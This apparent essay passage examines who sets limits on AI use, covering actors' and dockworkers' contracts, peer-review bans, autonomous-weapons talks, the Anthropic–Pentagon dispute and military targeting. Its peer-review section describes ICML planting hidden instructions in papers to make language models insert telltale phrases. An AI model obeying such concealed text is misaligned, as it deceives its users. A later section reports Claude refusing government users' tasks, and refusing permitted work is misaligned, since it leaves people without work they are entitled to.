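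SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, obtained a stricter rule on "synthetic performers" in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines these as performers made entirely with generative AI that don't copy a particular person. The 2023 contract only required producers to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor.

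Producers may now use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The comparison with a double matters because a double can already do most of what a synthetic performer can, including dangerous stunts. The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval* reports that if the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more in damages than an actor would have earned for the part.

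The union expects this to leave only a handful of unusual cases, but that will depend on what arbitrators accept as value, and they have had little time to decide anything. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI, much as Green proposes for government agencies. A synthetic performer that did something no actor or double could do would meet that burden.

Only 19.3% of eligible members voted on the contract, and 91.4% of those who voted approved it, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. A union can claim to speak for the people who bear the consequences, but most actors did not express a view in this vote.

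### Cranes on the East Coast docks

The dockworkers' contract contains the clearest ban of the three. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents workers at container ports from Maine to Texas, reached a six-year agreement with the employers after a three-day strike in October 2024. Nearly 99% of those who voted approved it, according to the ILA (2025).

The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' alliance, forbids "fully-automated" terminals and container equipment until the end of September 2030. It also forbids remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. The rules apply whether or not the automation uses AI. The previous contract also banned full automation (S&P Global, 2023).

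The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". Under that definition alone, a port could perhaps comply by having one person watch a screen while machines did everything else, so the contract also sets staffing rules. New cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remotely operated, but an operator must control their vertical and horizontal movements. There must be at least one operator per crane whenever the port is serving trucks and ships at the same time. The union has used its power over port automation as a whole to secure human control of individual lifts.

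For other technology, an employer must notify the union before buying it and describe its effects on safety, productivity and jobs. The two sides have 120 days to agree locally. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues, and unresolved disputes must go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator's decision is binding, so the union can delay a new system for six months or more and influence how many people work with it, but can't veto it. A port that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

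| | What employers may not do | When the union must be told or consulted | What employers must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Require a writer to write with AI | When a writer receives AI text, and in meetings twice a year | Full screenplay rates for rewriting an AI draft |
| Writers, 2026 | Nothing new | When a company sells scripts for AI training | Nothing new |
| Actors, 2026 | Use synthetic performers that lack "significant additional value" | Arbitration if the two sides disagree | Damages, if an arbitrator awards them |
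| Dockworkers, 2024–2030 | Use fully automated equipment or remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Before buying most other technology | $10,000 a day for violations |

The charge of self-protection fits the dockworkers best. Importers and shoppers pay for slow ports but had no part in the negotiations. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). The union's president, Harold Daggett, has shown members a video with the claim that automation eliminated about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Those losses would harm the workers, but they don't establish that the public is better off without automation.

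The ban may cost the public less than the operators suggest. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Better AI could change that before 2030, and the ban would then cost more.

An alternative is to allow the technology and compensate the people who lose work, as happened on the docks when shipping containers began to replace loose cargo. Employers and the union's New York members went to arbitration, and in 1960 the arbitrators allowed the containers but made employers pay up to $1 a ton into a fund whenever other workers had loaded or unloaded them. The current contract still requires such royalties, which supplement dockworkers' wages and help pay for their health care. These payments let everyone else have the cheaper technology, but they don't save the jobs, which Daggett's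 members evidently wanted to keep.

### AI in peer review

Scientists review each other's work to decide which research deserves money or publication. Funders and conferences choose the reviewers, so they can set the rules for reviewing without a strike or a lawsuit. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them (NIH, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023).

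The demand for the ban came partly from scientists. Kaiser (2023), in *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, describes how the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard a colleague praise ChatGPT for drafting reviews, while others nodded. A letter from Siegle probably helped prompt the ban.

The NIH cited confidentiality. Reviewers who paste an unpublished idea into a chatbot have "no guarantee of where data are being sent", according to the notice as SSTI quotes it. The National Science Foundation, another public funder, gave the same reason that December in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). Running the model on the reviewer's own computer would largely remove this objection, so confidentiality gives little support to a permanent ban.

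By 2026, AI conferences had to decide how reviewers could use AI. The policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers use it if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. This leaves peer review open to AI and relies on each reviewer to check the output. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about 21% of the conference's reviews were entirely AI-written.

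The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried two rules at once. Policy A forbade reviewers to use language models, and Policy B allowed some uses, such as giving the paper to a model that would keep it private. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could require Policy A for their papers. ICML gathered more evidence than most bodies do before closing a domain to AI. Its *LLM Policy* says the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy at random to compare the results.

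The organisers also tested whether reviewers kept their word. They hid instructions in the papers that people would not see but that would lead a language model to use certain unusual phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews for those phrases, and people checked each match. The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, according to Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks*. For 51 of them, it flagged more than half of their reviews.

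The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but this understates how often reviewers broke the ban, because the total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed AI. If half of all reviews fell under each policy, the rate among those who had promised not to use AI would be about 2%. The trap also missed anyone who rewrote the model's text or described the paper to it in their own words. Pangram's estimate for the other conference used a different method, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that ICML's ban worked.

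ICML announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the reviewers who violated its LLM policies were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong presumably lost papers as well.

Dockworkers have reason to report an automated crane, because they benefit from the ban and would notice a crane on the quay. Reviewers, however, work alone, unpaid and often late, and can save several hours by breaking the rule. Professional bodies may therefore need traps like ICML's to enforce a limit that their members find inconvenient.

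That inconvenience is also the best answer to the charge that reviewers were protecting themselves, since the ban made their lives harder for the benefit of authors. These reviewers knew what language models could do, and many had built them. Most were also authors, and under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, anyone who required human review for their own paper had to be willing to review other people's without AI.

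## Who decides on AI in war

Nobody can enforce rules on a major army the way a conference can reject the paper of a reviewer who breaks its rules. But governments can agree on limits with one another, companies can attach conditions to the AI they sell, and legislatures can restrict their own countries' forces. In 2026 the US government resisted both international limits and company conditions, and Congress had not yet decided on limits of its own.

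### The weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. For more than ten years, members have also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

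Most supporters of new rules want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the version the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2021, states would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets and the area and duration of use, and require a person to supervise and be able to step in. The bans are a form of collective authority over where AI operates, while the duty to supervise is closer to oversight of individual attacks.

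The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist, a legal news service. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. That is more than the 86 votes a decision would need under a two-thirds rule.

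Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last days of the conference.

| | Proposed text | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" | Every operative part was now in dispute |
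| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | It no longer had to be a treaty |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

The reference to the two-part approach was the last phrase to be removed. Russia had reportedly objected to it and to the word "negotiate", and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference adopted the final wording on 21 November. An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will states decide whether it should be binding, and they will again need consensus.

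Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Russia and the United States can each stop the draft from becoming a treaty within the CCW, so Thöni's view is easier to defend if the draft proves useful elsewhere.

Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it was written for commanders who choose their targets, and most governments at the conference thought it didn't deal adequately with targeting by machines. A government may also fear that a ban would bind only the states that obey it.

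Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. The states most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a treaty on them too, and some members would probably leave when they expected a war.

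### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one narrower limit in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to accept than a ban on autonomous weapons because neither leader wanted to give up that decision and both had reason to fear an accident.

The statement reserves the final decision for people but allows AI to do much of the work leading up to it, such as interpreting satellite warnings or recommending a response. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. If a president's advisers all relied on the same AI, the president might have no such independent reason to doubt a warning.

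The statement has no legal force and provides for no inspections, so either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. Biden left office two months after making it. In December 2024 Congress separately made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. This gives the limit some basis in American law, although a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

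### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over limits the company had set. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

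Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the terms through the software, so it relied on the department to comply.

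In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, exchanged drafts over the winter without reaching agreement.

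Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and label it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

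Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, while the armed forces were still using Claude.

Meanwhile the department reached a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the clause on lawful purposes. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, OpenAI also negotiated safeguards that reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance and forbid its models from directing fully autonomous weapons. If so, the two companies wanted similar limits. But OpenAI's contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards would prevent anything the law allows.

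### Two courts, two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Such designations had previously targeted companies linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued over each designation. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before it while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts then reached opposite conclusions.

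| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Claude a risk? | No more than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect | Yes, and the department had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
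| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down this designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down afterwards. She also noted that officials had kept discussing a newer model, Mythos, with the company, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

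The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about how the model itself might behave. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

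Contract limits and model refusals are different problems, because a contract clause can't stop software in the middle of an operation, whereas a model's training can make it refuse. Lin looked at one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security work. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An army has good reason to test for refusals, but that reason applies to any company's model, and OpenAI's models are black boxes too.

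The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and that Congress had other threats in mind when it passed the law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since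 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the military and its contractors may not use Claude in the systems the surviving designation covers.

### Why the government should decide

Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in war, but they have no such power over Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can attach conditions to vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

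The argument gets stronger as armies depend more on a few AI companies. If Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, another supplier could rule out helping a particular ally, and the country's defence policy would partly depend on what companies were willing to sell. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials phoned for permission. If he described the offer accurately, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its two limits.

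The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted much of this, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. But the argument mainly supports the government's freedom to buy AI elsewhere, which Lin said nobody disputed. It doesn't explain why a company that declines a contract term should also lose its other customers, as Hegseth's order to contractors would have required.

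### Why a company may refuse

Anthropic's case was partly about performance. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a developer is likely to know more than its customers about how its model fails. This objection would weaken as the model improved. Refusing this use was also not an attempt to take over the department's authority, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

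His objection to mass surveillance was more fundamental, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of a linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. An intelligence agency with only a few such people has to save them for its most important targets. With AI that understands every dialect, the agency could listen to almost everyone for very little extra money. The shortage of analysts used to protect people whom the law did not, so a company that ends the shortage has some reason to put another protection in its place.

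Others in the industry saw a danger to themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

A company's refusal is still a poor way to keep AI out of a domain, since the government can go to a competitor. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. A company can also change its terms when it needs money or has new owners. As Rosen points out, neither Anthropic's limits nor OpenAI's forbid mass surveillance of foreigners, who have no vote in the United States and so have the least protection.

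### Why Congress should decide

Few laws address autonomous weapons, so the phrase "all lawful uses" does little to restrict them. No American statute bans them. The main American rule is a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before use. Rosen notes that this directive is internal policy. A defence secretary can rewrite it, so the official who wants the freedom to use AI also writes most of the rules for using it.

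Rosen concludes that contracts are no substitute for proper rules. Companies and officials negotiate contracts in private, and OpenAI made its deal quickly and without oversight by Congress. A statute would answer the government's complaint about unelected executives and give Anthropic the limits it wanted, if a majority agreed with them. It would bind every supplier, and a new defence secretary could not cancel it. The US Constitution already gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

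The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to write limits into the defence bill for 2027. Congress has so far done less. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would instead create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could help Congress decide on limits later, but voluntary guidance would not prohibit any military use of AI.

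*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an online account by someone who attended a July hearing, mentions language in a pending defence bill that addresses the dispute directly. The language would stop the department from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. It would protect companies that refuse, but would not settle what the military may do with the AI it buys from others.

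Legislators also have weaknesses. Much of what they would need to know is secret, and they may be slow to change a rule that turns out to be dangerous in battle. A president may argue that a detailed rule interferes with command of the armed forces. These are reasons to legislate on broad questions, such as whether a weapon may choose human targets by itself, and to leave tactics to commanders. An American statute also would not bind Russia or China, which is why supporters of limits keep seeking an international agreement through talks in Geneva.

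### A thousand targets in a day

Maven has grown into a system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds or less.

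Reviewers work in parallel, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 50 teams would have had 72 minutes. Planners could also have examined many of the targets before the war. Outsiders can't work out how careful the reviews were without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when they started.

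Speed still limits what a reviewer can do. Fourteen minutes may be enough to read a file and confirm that the coordinates match, but perhaps not to order a new satellite image or ask someone who knows the area. Rostoum expects AI to increase the number of possible targets and shorten the time for reviewing each one, so that people gradually move from judging every case to handling only the exceptions. To review ten times as many targets with the same care, a commander would need about ten times as many reviewers.

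One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. AI's role in the deaths has not been established. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

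Anthropic's part is also unclear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this one. His uncertainty fits Lin's finding that the company can't see how the military uses its model.

The reported causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, a second reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too, and only a fresh source of information would have helped. If officers ignored warnings, someone needed the authority to stop the strike. If they trusted the AI too much, more time and training might have helped, though experiments on automation bias offer only limited support for this.

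A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven if people approved each strike, as Amodei said they do. Anthropic's two limits didn't cover it either. Rosen says that neither law nor policy has properly addressed AI that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. Keeping AI out of this part of war would take a different limit, such as one on using AI to choose targets in towns. None of the governments or companies in these disputes had made that their main demand.

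### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion is a little closer to Anthropic's position than to a general ban on military AI. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the paper *Beyond Killer Robots*, with 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

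| | AI informs people | AI works under some human control | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

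People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated fully autonomous killing, the last use in the table, lowest. But only British respondents rated it below the midpoint of the scale on average, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a defence system, and people might have been less willing to accept an autonomous weapon that searched for targets.

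People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and those more willing to use military force were somewhat more likely to support it. People who objected on principle to machines that kill gave the six uses almost the same average rating as others did, but were less supportive of fully autonomous killing. Those who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they feared what other countries would do with it.

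Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so the deadlock in Geneva is probably due more to governments than to deep disagreement between their publics. But the survey left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, where people have more direct experience of such weapons. And its questions were about which uses were appropriate, not whether a president, a company or a legislature should decide.

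Respondents saw the use of AI to identify targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does, as one of the more acceptable lethal uses. They answered in January, before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab.
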